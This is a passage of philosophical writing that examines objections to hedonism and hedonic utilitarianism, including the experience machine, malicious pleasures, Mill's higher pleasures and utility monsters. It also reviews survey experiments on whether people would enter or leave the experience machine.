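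Bramble replies that no family could fake love so well for so many years. The deceived man would miss out on some of the pleasures of love and would probably feel an alienation he could not explain. This is convincing as a prediction about real families, but the critic can choose a smaller deception. Suppose a devoted husband had one brief affair forty years ago, and his wife never found out. It is easy to believe that the affair did not change her experiences. Some people will still think her marriage went a little less well for her than she believed, though others will think the affair made no difference.

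Bramble suspects that two perfectly matching streams of experience, like those in Crisp's comparison, would belong to one person. This is hard to accept. If Polly's machine failed when she was 60, Polly would die and Molly would carry on, so they cannot be the same person.

Bramble's own example gives more support to hedonism. A "Same-Experiences Machine" works out what a person would experience if she stayed outside, and then gives her those same experiences. Bramble thinks that plugging in would make her no better or worse off, though he expects some readers to disagree. Like Crisp's comparison, the example keeps experience fixed and changes only the contact with reality. People who judge that Polly is worse off but that this machine is harmless need to find a relevant difference between the cases or give up one of the judgements.

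### Admiration and pity

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the real life may seem better, but they doubt that this is a judgement about well-being. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that the real life is morally better because it contributes something to the world and the simulated one does not. They think readers let this moral difference affect their view of how good the life was for the person living it. Silverstein extends the point to other kinds of value, arguing that a life in the tank may be unattractive, or waste abilities central to human nature, and still go well for the person in it.

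The moral explanation fits Crisp's composer well, because her music presumably gave pleasure to many people, while the child gave pleasure to nobody and was the victim of a terrible crime. It fits the businessmen less well, because the deceived man may have done just as much for others as the man whose family loved him. A hedonist can say that the deceived man's family wronged him, and that readers too quickly infer from this that he was badly off.

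Neither explanation applies to a case in which two amateur astronomers each spend thirty happy years on a theory about a distant star. One theory is true, and the other rests on a flaw in a lens. Both astronomers die convinced that they were right, and fires destroy their notes before anyone reads them. Nobody has deceived either of them, and neither has added anything to human knowledge. The successful astronomer still seems to have had the better life, though the difference is smaller than the one between the businessmen. If so, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's explanation is incomplete.

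What remains could be admiration for a real discovery. Silverstein doubts that we can fully separate such admiration from our views about well-being. We can try by asking what we would want for someone we love, for her own sake. Nozick asks whether we would wish our children a life of great satisfaction in which critics and friends snicker at their work behind their backs, their partners deceive them and their own children detest them. Few parents would, which supports the critic. But it doesn't settle the matter, because parents also want their children to be honest and brave, and not always because it would be good for the children.

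Sidgwick gave hedonists a different reply, that caring about things other than pleasure is a good way to get it. As Crisp explains, a tennis player who gets into the game and tries to win will enjoy it more than one who keeps trying to maximise her own pleasure. In the same way, people who value friendship and truth for their own sakes may be happier for it. So a hedonist can have good reason to care about things other than pleasure, but this does not show that Molly and Polly are equally well off, since truth and friendship bring Molly no more pleasure than Polly gets from their imitations. To explain the judgement away, the hedonist has to add that we go on valuing such things out of habit even where they bring no extra pleasure. That claim about where our beliefs come from needs its own argument.

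### When the real life costs nothing

Weijers and Nicholls also object to comparing lives that contain equal pleasure. They argue that even a convinced hedonist should prefer the real life if she has the slightest doubt about hedonism, because she gives up no pleasure by choosing it. They call the added contact with reality a "freebie".

Let *p* be the probability she gives to reality being good in itself, and *r* the well-being it would then add. If the two lives are equally pleasant, the real one has an expected advantage of *pr*, which is above zero unless she is certain of hedonism. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure of hedonism, and thinks that if reality did count, a lifetime of it would be worth 20 points. She should prefer the real life by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, and should choose the machine if it offered more than 1 extra point of pleasure. Her preference for the real life when the pleasure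 is equal shows only that she is not certain of hedonism.

The same comparison can be used against desire theorists. Two lives might fulfil exactly the same desires, though one is cheerful throughout and the other gloomy. Weijers and Nicholls think even a staunch desire theorist should choose the cheerful one. If such choices could refute hedonism, they could refute the desire theory too. Someone who thinks well-being has several components can welcome both results, but would still have to show that the choices come from insight rather than caution.

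The objection works well against arguments based on what people would choose. Its force against Lin's argument is less clear, because his premise is that one man is better off, not that anyone would prefer to be him. A woman who takes a free umbrella on a clear morning need not believe that it will rain. But a reader may sincerely judge that Molly was better off than Polly without hedging any bets. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life, preferring it and intuitively valuing it more usually come to the same thing. This is plausible for the quick answers people give in surveys, but less so for the judgments of philosophers who have thought about the case for years and have the option of answering "equal".

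Weijers and Nicholls suggest returning to cases in which the real life is the less happy one. They would describe one person who is very happy in a machine and another who is only slightly happy in the real world, then ask people to rate out of ten how good each life was for the person who lived it. This would let people rate the two lives as equally good.

Nozick imagines another case, about the order of pleasures in a life. One person's happiness rises steadily from 2 to 8 over sixty years, while another's falls steadily from 8 to 2. Each life contains 300 point-years of happiness, an average of 5 over sixty years. Nozick thinks most of us would prefer the rising life and would give up some happiness to have it.

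The curves already include the pleasures of hope, so a hedonist can't explain the appeal of a rising life by saying that hope makes it more pleasant. A better reply is that preferring lives that end well could be a mistake like the one in the cold-water experiment, where most of the students chose the trial with more pain because it ended more gently. But a person may also care, as she lives, that her life is getting better, and people are unlikely to care about ninety seconds of cold water in that way. If Nozick is right, adding up pleasures leaves something out even if pleasure is the only good thing in a life.

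### Moore's and Ross's worlds

Some older cases compare whole worlds. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore imagined one world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and another that was just a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world exist, even if no one ever had seen or could see either one.

No one lives in these worlds, so the case has no bearing on what makes a life go well. Silverstein notes that Moore used "intrinsic value" for a kind of goodness that need not be good for anyone. A hedonist about well-being can therefore agree with Moore, who was arguing against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure has value. Hedonic utilitarians have to reject his verdict because they are also welfarists.

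Hedonists can reply that it is hard to imagine a landscape without picturing it and enjoying the view. Weijers and Nicholls also include the heap of filth among the cases that offer a freebie, since the beautiful world requires no sacrifice from anyone. So we should ask what we would sacrifice for it. It would be strange to let a child have an hour's headache so that a planet nobody will ever see could have better sunsets. Moore himself wrote later in the book that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the awareness of beauty. By the time of his *Ethics* (1912), he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling. The case is therefore weak evidence against hedonic utilitarianism.

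In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross compared two imaginary worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable. In the other, the reverse is true. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate to call the first world better. He also compared worlds with equal pleasure but different amounts of virtue or knowledge.

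Utilitarians often say that we want the wicked to suffer because punishment deters them. But deterrence cannot fully explain Ross's verdict, because the totals already include its effects. Many people would also make sacrifices to give others what they deserve, but few would do so for unseen sunsets. Those who believe in retribution would punish a murderer even if it did no one any good. A hedonic utilitarian must say that this would make the world worse.

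But Ross's case doesn't count against hedonism about well-being, and may even depend on something like it. If happiness were not good for the vicious, it would be hard to see why their having it was unfair. Feldman accepts that desert matters and adjusts the value of pleasures and pains according to whether people deserve them. This keeps a close link between value and pleasure but gives up the simple sum that Bentham wanted.

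### What the rival theories gain

If Polly is worse off than Molly, we still need to explain why. Suppose both twins want to see Japan. Molly goes there, while Polly only has experiences just like those of going. A desire theorist can say that Polly is worse off because this wish, like most of the important wishes of her life, never came true. Hawkins points out that someone else might instead say it is because of her ignorance, since nearly everything Polly believes about her life is false. To separate these explanations, Hawkins compares four lives that differ only in whether a desire comes true and whether the person knows the result. The table shows how these lives would rank under two simple theories, one that counts only the fulfilment of desires and one that counts only knowledge.

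| What happens | Only fulfilment counts | Only knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|
| The desire fails and she knows | Worse | Better |
| The desire comes true and she knows | Better | Better |
| The desire fails and she never knows | Worse | Worse |
| The desire comes true and she never knows | Better | Worse |

The comparison between Molly and Polly cannot show which of these theories is right, because Polly lacks both knowledge and fulfilment. An objective list theorist can count both as goods, along with friendship and achievement. As *Lopsided Lives* (2017) explains, someone who lists several goods can rank the real life higher even though the two lives are equally pleasant. It is much harder to say how much higher. Hawkins allows that Polly may still be better off than someone in the real world who is desperately poor, ill and alone, so a theorist who lists reality as a good must also say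 how much pleasure it takes to make up for its absence.

Preference theorists face a problem when someone wants to plug into the experience machine. Suppose Ivo knows exactly what the machine does, has thought about it for years and would like nothing better. If well-being is getting what one wants, life in the machine seems to be the best life for him. But most people think this is not a good life, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the machine may also be a problem for the preference theory. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the conventional view that it is a problem only for hedonists. Counting only informed desires does not help, because Ivo is fully informed. If he cares only about how his life feels, preference theorists will judge his life by the same things as theorists who count only states of mind.

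A preference theorist could count the desires Ivo has once he is inside. He wants to be climbing Everest and believes he is, but he is lying in a tank. Thousands of his desires will fail in this way without his knowing. If each of them counts, plugging in could be a disaster for him even though it was what he most wanted. Whether it is depends on how the theorist weighs one earlier wish about his whole life against many later wishes about particular things, and it is not obvious which should prevail.

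Nozick wrote that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that its importance is why we desire it. An objective list theorist can agree and say that Ivo would be missing something good. But Ivo may reply that he understands what he would be giving up and sees nothing in it for him. Peter Railton, whom Bramble quotes, thought that a person's good must be something that person would find at least somewhat attractive if rational and aware, and that any other view would be "intolerably alienated". People who care nothing for pleasure can make the same complaint against hedonism.

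## Imagined cases: pleasures that seem worthless or count too much

Other critics focus on pleasures that hedonism counts rather than goods it may have missed. These pleasures seem to add nothing to a life or to the world, or even to make things worse. The critics need a pair of cases in which one contains more pleasure than the other but is no better.

### Malicious pleasure

A sadist enjoys other people's pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Franz Brentano thought that "pleasure in the bad" has no value and is itself bad. This objection to hedonism works best when the pleasure is about something bad, not merely caused by it. If a man enjoys a warm coat without knowing that forced labourers made it, most people would still say that the warmth is good for him. The sadist enjoys the suffering itself, and his pleasure would vanish if he found out that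 his victim was acting.

A hedonist can reply that cruelty benefits the sadist so long as he feels no guilt and doesn't get into trouble. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, moral standards may have no bearing on well-being. But a hedonic utilitarian must also say that the sadist's pleasure makes the world better, even if the victim's pain far outweighs it.

Suppose a crowd gathers to watch a man being beaten. He suffers pain at −10 points an hour for two hours, then fear and injury at −1 point an hour for 1,000 hours, for a total of −1,020. Each spectator enjoys the beating at +2 points an hour for two hours, for a total of +4. The overall sum is −620 with 100 spectators, but it rises to +180 with 300, and hedonic utilitarianism then implies that the beating is better than no beating.

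But the crowd could watch a wrestling match instead. If the match would give each spectator 3 points, the beating adds only 1 point each, and it takes more than 1,020 spectators to outweigh the man's loss. If they would enjoy the match just as much as the beating, no crowd is large enough. Cruel entertainment also does harm later. If watching the beating makes each spectator a little harsher at home, and his family loses 1 point over the next year, the beating's advantage over wrestling disappears.

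These replies make it very unlikely that a hedonic utilitarian would ever have to approve of such a spectacle. They do not help if the critic stipulates that a million people are watching, nothing else would please them as much, and the spectacle has no effect on how they behave. In the interview *Twenty Questions*, Singer accepts that it would be right to torture one child to save a vast number of people from suffering as bad or worse. He adds that such situations are so improbable that we do well to feel that torturing a child is always wrong. A utilitarian could say the same about the crowd, though this is harder to accept when the benefit is amusement rather than relief from agony.

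It is also unclear how much of the objection concerns malice. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and in great pain. Nobody can free the technician without interrupting a football match that millions are enjoying. Many people think the match should stop, though there is nothing wrong with enjoying football, so their objection must be to adding up small pleasures until they outweigh one person's agony.

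To judge malicious pleasure on its own, we need a case where the pain is the same with or without it. Suppose a hospital patient is in pain that nobody can relieve. A stranger in the next room listens with delight, tells no one and dies that night. By Bentham's calculation, this is better than if the stranger had been bored. Most people find that hard to believe. A hedonist can say that we dislike what the delight shows about the stranger, and that this dislike is useful because people who enjoy others' suffering usually go on to cause it. That explanation is plausible, and few of us would accept even a mild headache to make the stranger bored instead. But explaining the reaction does not show that it is mistaken.

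### The philosophy of swine

Some pleasures seem base even though they harm nobody. Critics of the ancient Epicureans compared them to pigs, and Mill's opponents called hedonism "a doctrine worthy only of swine". Bramble quotes a modern example from Feldman, in which a man called Porky lives in a pigsty and gets great pleasure from sex with the pigs. He has no friends and knows nothing of interest, but he is never ill, lonely or bored. If his pleasures are strong enough and last long enough, a hedonist has to say that Porky is better off than most people. Critics think that no amount of this pleasure could make his life very good.

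In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill first gives the Epicureans' answer that their accusers insult human beings by supposing them capable only of a pig's pleasures. He then says that earlier utilitarians preferred mental pleasures to bodily ones mainly because they last longer, cost less and are safer. Mill accepts this argument but adds that some pleasures are better in kind.

Mill's test relies on competent judges, people who know both pleasures and can enjoy both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, regardless of any moral obligation to prefer it, that pleasure is more desirable. If they would choose it even though it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. Mill was sure that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was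 more satisfied. He thought a fool might disagree, but only because the fool has experienced just one of the two kinds of pleasure.

Many people who can enjoy poetry spend their evenings on something easier. Mill answers that some of them give in to temptation, as people do when they damage their health for a pleasure they know is worth less. Others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures because their work and company gave them no chance to use it. This is partly true, but it makes Mill's test hard to fail, because anyone who calmly prefers the easier pleasure risks being disqualified as a judge.

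Mill also attributes the judges' choice to pride, love of liberty and, above all, a sense of dignity. If a woman refuses to become a contented fool because it would be undignified, her refusal may show that she values dignity, not that her present pleasures are better as pleasures. Mill holds that dignity is part of her happiness, and that the fool is merely content.

Even judges who care only about how an experience feels can get it wrong, as most of the students did in the cold-water experiment. Mill defends relying on experienced judges by saying that we have no other way to decide. We also have to ask people who have felt both to find out which of two pains is sharper, or whether a pleasure is worth a certain pain. But this shows only that experienced people are the best witnesses we have, and they could be the best witnesses to the amount of pleasure without telling us anything about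 a separate quality.

### Quality or quantity

Critics since Moore have put a dilemma to Mill. Suppose an hour of poetry and an hour of pushpin, a simple children's game, are equally pleasant, and Mill says that the hour of poetry is better. If he means that it contains more pleasure after all, then the quality of a pleasure is just its quantity. If he means that it is better although it contains no more pleasure, then something else must make it better, such as the use of the intellect, and pleasure is not the only thing that adds value.

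A defender of Mill can say that one property makes something a pleasure, that other properties make some pleasures better than others, and that only pleasures have value. This view is consistent, but the defender still has to explain why intellectual content should improve a pleasure if such content has no value of its own.

Singer avoids the dilemma by rejecting the idea of higher pleasures. He agrees with Bentham that pushpin is as good as poetry if the quantity of pleasure is the same, but he thinks the quantities are likely to differ. People tire of mere games, while someone who has learned to appreciate poetry can go on finding more in it. Suppose pushpin gives 4 points an hour in the first year, then 3, 2 and 1, and nothing after that. Poetry gives 1 point an hour in the first year and half a point more each year. For someone who spends one hour a week on either, ten years of pushpin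 add up to 520 points and ten years of poetry to 1,690, so we have good reason to teach children poetry.

Singer's defence depends on how people happen to respond. Someone who never tires of pushpin and finds every poem dull would be better off with pushpin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a woman who loves wallowing in mud with pigs and is bored by opera. That seems right, since making her sit through operas would do her no good. Porky is a harder case, because Feldman stipulates that he never gets bored.

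Heathwood accepts that Porky is well off and thinks we resist this because his life lacks dignity, virtue and achievement, which we confuse with well-being. Bramble finds this too much to accept and offers two other replies. One is that bodily pleasures are easy to notice but not especially pleasant. They start suddenly and have a definite place in the body, whereas the pleasures of love or learning build up slowly, spread through the whole of experience and keep our attention on something else, so we may underestimate them. If so, Porky has less pleasure than Feldman's description suggests. But a critic can restore the objection by supposing that Porky spends more years in the sty.

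Bramble's other reply deals with the extra years. He claims that a pleasure exactly like earlier ones adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes. Heathwood objected that Porky could move to new farms and new animals, and Bramble answered that Porky would mostly get the same pleasures again. A serious problem with this reply is that it implies a familiar cup of morning coffee is good only for its effects, such as making someone readier for new pleasures. If the same rule held for pain, a woman's hundredth migraine, if it felt exactly like the others, would be no worse for her in itself than a painless morning. If the rule holds only for pleasure, Bramble needs to explain why.

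### Contentment in bad conditions

Porky has chosen his life, but some people are content with little because they have never had a chance at more. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. A landless labourer or a wife whose husband controls everything she does may be cheerful, because constant grief would make life unbearable. Sen thought that if we judge well-being only by pleasure or satisfied desire, we will underestimate how badly off such people are.

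The mistake could affect who gets help. Suppose a government can dig only one well. In one village, 100 people walk five miles for water but no longer mind, so a well would add 1 point a day to each person's pleasure. In another, 100 people walk half a mile and resent it, so a well would add 2 points each. A hedonic utilitarian would have to choose the second village, and the people in the first would go without a well because they have got used to a longer walk.

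Part of this problem is measurement. A woman who says that she can't complain may still be tired, anxious and in pain for most of the day, and a hedonist counts how she feels rather than what she says. Hedonists can also draw on Mill's distinction between happiness and contentment. He wrote that a being with a low capacity for enjoyment has the best chance of satisfying it fully, but a fully satisfied being may still have little pleasure. Finally, hedonists can compare her life with the one she could have had. If she feels +2 now and would feel +5 with schooling and an income of her own, hedonism implies that her deprivation makes her life 3 points an hour worse, however content she is.

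This does not cover someone who has adapted so completely that a freer life would feel no better. A hedonist has to say that she loses nothing by her confinement. People who disagree usually believe that freedom or the use of one's abilities is good in itself, so the case raises the same dispute as that of Molly and Polly. Preference theorists face a similar difficulty, because she may no longer want a freer life. They can ask what she would want if she knew what such a life was like, but her upbringing may have shaped that preference too.

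### Feldman's adjustments

Feldman deals with worthless pleasures by keeping pleasure as the only thing with value but letting its value depend on more than its intensity and duration. He thinks pleasure is an attitude, and an attitude has an object, so he can ask whether the object is real or worth enjoying. The table lists four versions of this approach and his view of each, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pleasure and the Good Life* describes it.

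| Version of hedonism | What raises or lowers a pleasure's value | Feldman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-adjusted | Whether the thing enjoyed is true | Thinks the objection behind it fails |
| Altitude-adjusted | Whether the object is high or low in Mill's sense | Offers it to objectors |
| Desert-adjusted | Whether the object deserves to be enjoyed | Is sympathetic but does not adopt it |
| Subject's desert-adjusted | Whether the person deserves the pleasure | Adopts it for the value of worlds, not of lives |

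The truth adjustment would lower the value of the deceived businessman's pleasure in his family's love. Quality in Mill's sense could not do this if it has to be something the person experiences, because the businessman never experiences the deception. Feldman himself thinks people who pity the man are looking at his life from outside when they should imagine living it. He also suspects people who look down on base pleasures are projecting their own tastes onto someone who does not share them.

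Reducing the value of malicious pleasure rules out the beating for every size of crowd only if that value falls to zero or below. If the spectators' pleasure counts for a tenth of its usual value, each contributes 0.4 points instead of 4. With no other entertainment on offer, it then takes 2,551 spectators instead of 256 to outweigh the beaten man's loss. Giving malicious pleasure a negative value implies that a pleasure can be bad, which Bentham would never have accepted.

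Moore objected to Mill that such a view includes several goods and so is no longer hedonism. Feldman replies that everything with basic value on these theories is still a pleasure or a pain. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this reply misses the deeper worry, because hedonism's guiding idea was that only more pleasure or less pain makes a life better.

A numerical example supports both sides. Suppose *P* is the pleasure someone takes in a belief, and *T* is 1 if the belief is true and 0.2 if it is false. A truth-adjusted theory gives the pleasure a value of *P* × *T*, while an objective list theory might give *P* + *T*. An astronomer who makes a great discovery but takes no pleasure in it gains 0 on the adjusted theory and 1 on the list theory. So Feldman is right that truth is not a separate good on the adjusted theory. But if two people each take 10 points of pleasure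 in a belief, and only one of the beliefs is true, the adjusted theory values their pleasures at 10 and 2. Hedonism as defined so far would count those pleasures equally, so the adjusted theory belongs with the hybrid theories.

Whatever the adjusted view is called, a hedonic utilitarian who adopts it must decide how much each pleasure is worth before adding them up. This takes away some of hedonism's appeal, since it was attractive partly because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

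### The utility monster

Even innocent pleasures can seem to count too much if one being has enough of them. Nozick imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose 100 people would each have 10 points of well-being if they ate their food and −20 if they went hungry, while a monster would gain 50 points from each person's food. If the people eat, the total is 1,000. If the monster eats everything, it gains 5,000 and the people are at −2,000, for a total of 3,000, so a utilitarian has to give the monster the food.

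Any utilitarian who adds up well-being and sets no limit on how much one being can have faces the same result, even if the points measure something other than pleasure. They could measure the strength of satisfied preferences, if the monster wants the food badly enough, or knowledge, friendship and achievement, if the monster is exceptionally good at all three.

One standard reply, going back to Parfit, is that we cannot really imagine such a being. Chappell suggests in *Negative Utility Monsters* that when we try, we picture someone only a little happier than a very happy person. Starving everyone for that creature's sake would be wrong on utilitarian grounds too, so our reaction does not conflict with the theory.

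A critic might make the gains easier to imagine by spreading them over time, so that each sacrifice gives the monster another happy century. Chappell doubts that this works, because a second fifty years seems to add less to a life than the first. Someone with fifty more good years ahead would be foolish to trade them for a gamble with equal chances of a hundred good years and instant death. A hedonic utilitarian can't easily use this reply, since Bentham's sum makes the two options equally good if every year is equally pleasant. The sum sets no limit on how much a long-lived monster can gain, and for the same reason a contented oyster that lives for ages is a problem for the view.

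Chappell then changes the example to a monster that can't die and is in agony at every moment. A resource that would spare a human being a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. If we had resources that belonged to nobody, it would seem right to give the monster all of them. So it isn't absurd to let one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's. Chappell admits it is less obvious that people should give up what they already have, or their lives, but he thinks the utilitarian answer is still defensible.

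The important difference between the two monsters may be that Nozick's is already doing well. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they would help the suffering monster long before the happy one. If this is the difference, Nozick's case is a vivid example of the old complaint that utilitarians give no extra weight to the worst off. The objection is then less original, but that is no reason for someone who found it convincing to change her mind. Prioritarians also face a similar problem, since they may have to impose great harm on everyone else to give the slightest relief to someone who is badly enough off.

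Some people may simply want to spread benefits around. In another of Chappell's examples, the monster starts at −220 and nine other people start at −200 each. There are ten resources, and each can raise the monster by 2 points or another person by 1. Giving the monster all ten brings everybody to −200, a total of −2,000. Giving one to each leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199, a total of −2,009. Anyone who prefers equal shares has to accept a lower total and a worse position for the one who suffers most. Chappell argues that identical treatment is fair only when people's needs are the same.

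### Separate persons

People accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid worse toothache later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* describes utilitarians as extending this reasoning from one life to many, so that harming one person can be worthwhile if it prevents greater harm to others. The American philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". This complaint became so common that Shaw (1999) called it "a virtual mantra" in *Contemporary ethics*.

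If Ana goes through 10 points of pain now for 15 points of pleasure next year, she comes out 5 ahead. If Ana goes through the pain and Ben gets the pleasure, the sum is still +5, but Ana is 10 points worse off and gets nothing in return. Nozick said that using her in this way fails to respect the fact that she is a separate person. The objection also applies if the points measure satisfied preferences or items on an objective list, so giving up hedonism would not answer it.

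*Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes Hare's answer that to be concerned for people is to seek their good, and to be equally concerned for all of them is to give their interests equal weight. Utilitarians do this. They know that Ana and Ben are different people, and they count Ana's pain in full. So utilitarians do not ignore anyone, but Rawls's followers can reply that Hare's answer leaves out what matters most to Ana, which is that she suffers and gets nothing in return.

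Chappell's *Value Receptacles* describes a related complaint, that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for happiness. If happiness is what matters, it seems not to matter whose it is. Utilitarians can reply that Ana's pain is bad for Ana's sake and Ben's pleasure is good for Ben's, and that a gain to Ben can outweigh Ana's loss without cancelling it. A utilitarian who thinks this way has a reason to regret what happens to Ana even when it is right. But she will still make the trade, so the reply changes only her attitude toward it.

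Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, rejects the claim that adding benefits across people ignores their separateness. Doing without such adding is difficult. If gains to others could never justify a loss to one person, a city could not quarantine a healthy-looking traveller to stop an epidemic, or tax one resident to pay for another's treatment. Critics who allow quarantine usually say that a large harm to one person may outweigh any number of trivial harms to others, but not any number of serious ones. They then have to say where trivial harms end, which is hard because a series of small steps leads from a mild headache to years of agony. Utilitarians don't have to draw that line, but they must accept that enough headaches would outweigh the agony.

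## Experiments on the experience machine

Nozick expected his readers to refuse the experience machine, but he did not survey them. In *'Experience machines'*, the Dutch philosopher Frank Hindriks told Mousa (2024) that Nozick was "sharing his own intuition". Many others shared it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dan Weijers found 28 scholars who had written that the case refutes hedonism or every theory on which only mental states matter.

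Since 2010, researchers have presented the experience machine thought experiment and altered versions of it to students, online workers and professional philosophers. The answers help test whether people refuse to enter the machine because reality matters to them or for some other reason.

### Why people refuse

In August 2012, Weijers handed out surveys in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Weijers (2014) reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 offer refused it (84 per cent). In a study published in 2018, Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version, which 71 per cent refused, so most people in both studies answered as Nozick expected.

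Weijers also asked the students for their reasons. About 34 per cent of those who refused gave a reason that the story rules out, for instance that the machine might break down. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Another 10 per cent seemed to add details that are not in the story, and 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to part of this count because Weijers treated the complaint that the machine is "scary or unnatural" as a sign of an overactive imagination, although Nozick gave the machine's artificiality as a reason to stay out.

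Even if we accept the whole count and assume that no student belongs to more than one of these groups, excluding them all removes only about 35 of the 66 refusals. That leaves 31 refusals and 13 acceptances, so about 70 per cent of the remaining students still refuse.

But people often don't know why they made a choice, and may invent a reason afterwards. A student who dislikes big changes might write that reality matters to her. A better test is to change something that should make no difference and see whether people answer differently.

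### Already in the machine

The most discussed alteration concerns status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are because they are that way. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10 per cent swapped when given the chance, though one would expect about half to prefer the other gift. In a survey of electricity customers, some had a reliable but expensive supply and others a cheaper one that failed more often. About 60 per cent of each group preferred their own supply, and 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

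Nozick asks people to give up a familiar life for an unknown one, so a bias toward the familiar could produce refusals. Researchers can test this by reversing the choice, telling people that they are already in the machine and asking whether they want to leave. If people refused Nozick's offer because they value reality, they should now want to leave.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, presented a version of the experience machine to undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to the student's door and explains that, because of a mix-up, the student's whole life so far has been a computer program. The student can stay connected or go back to reality. De Brigard wrote several versions of the story, each with a different real life.

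| What the student learns about the real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Only that it is not at all like life so far | 41% |
| It is in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| It is that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The 13 per cent figure comes only from the prison version, in which three of 24 students chose a real prison cell over the life they knew. Someone who cares a great deal about reality could still agree with the other 21. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the figure with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine but does not mention the prison, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was.

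The Monaco version is more informative. The artist's life is real and presumably more pleasant, so both hedonists and people who value reality should choose it. Yet half the students stayed where they were. Something else must have influenced them, and De Brigard thinks it was status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, a 2025 chapter, De Brigard also mentions aversion to risk. But the sample was very small. If 12 of 24 students choose reality, the true share among similar students could easily be anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent.

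A preference for the status quo biases answers to both versions of the story, towards reality in Nozick's and towards the machine in De Brigard's reversal. De Brigard's results are a good reason to distrust refusals of Nozick's original offer, but they are not evidence that people are indifferent to reality.

### Losing one's family

The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that by unplugging, De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew, not just a familiar routine. A woman who would not exchange her husband and children for a fortune in Monaco is not obviously making a mistake, so it may be wrong to call her choice a bias. When Smith stressed that people would have to start again in reality, 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's most similar version.

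In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much relationships matter. He recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and told them to ignore the effects on others and say what would be best for themselves. In a tidied-up version of Nozick's offer, 42 per cent of 140 people said they should accept. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends were already in machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68 per cent of this group said they should accept.

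Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. That goes a little too far, because a life without family or friends is also less pleasant, so a hedonist would expect the same change in the answers. The experiment shows that many people who stay out of the machine do so partly for the company, but not whether they value it for itself or for the pleasure it brings.

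In the first of these groups, people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept. They may have had less to lose, but Weijers warned that he had tested many possible predictors without correcting for how many he tried, so the pattern may be a fluke.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers's 2012 survey included a case meant to weaken status quo bias without reversing it. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching between them without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now choose to live entirely in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring everybody else and assuming the machine would never fail.

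About 55 per cent of the 77 students who read this version chose the machine, whereas 16 per cent had accepted Nozick's offer. But the two cases differ in several ways, so status quo bias need not explain the whole gap. In a run of the experiment the year before, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had already spent half his life in one, and 45 of 93 did so when he had not, a difference of 12 percentage points. In his 2018 talk, Weijers attributed another 12 points to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing distracting details from Nozick's story. People choosing for a stranger may be less influenced by attachment to their own lives, but they may also be more willing to settle for a comfortable life.

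The 55 per cent also need not be hedonists. Suppose a student thinks that contact with reality is worth 20 points of pleasure to Boris. She should choose the machine for him if it offers more than 20 extra points, whereas a hedonist, who gives contact with reality no value of its own, should choose it for any gain in pleasure. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" and argues that many people hold it. That would explain why 87 per cent of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison but only 50 per cent preferred it to Monaco.

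By the same reasoning, the result is awkward for hedonists. Weijers told the students that experiences in the machine were "vastly more enjoyable", and about 45 per cent still thought Boris should choose reality. If they were weighing only pleasure against reality, they thought reality was worth more to him than a vast amount of pleasure. Some may have had other reasons, as in Nozick's case. Weijers concluded only that the new case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

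Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, also thinks that both sides have misread these answers. On his view, people are calculating what they would gain and lose, not reporting an intuition about what is valuable. This would explain why the majority changes from one version to the next, since each version offers different gains and losses. Stevenson also objects that participants had to choose between the machine and reality, and could not answer that they didn't know or that they found the choice very hard.

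### Pills and pure pleasure

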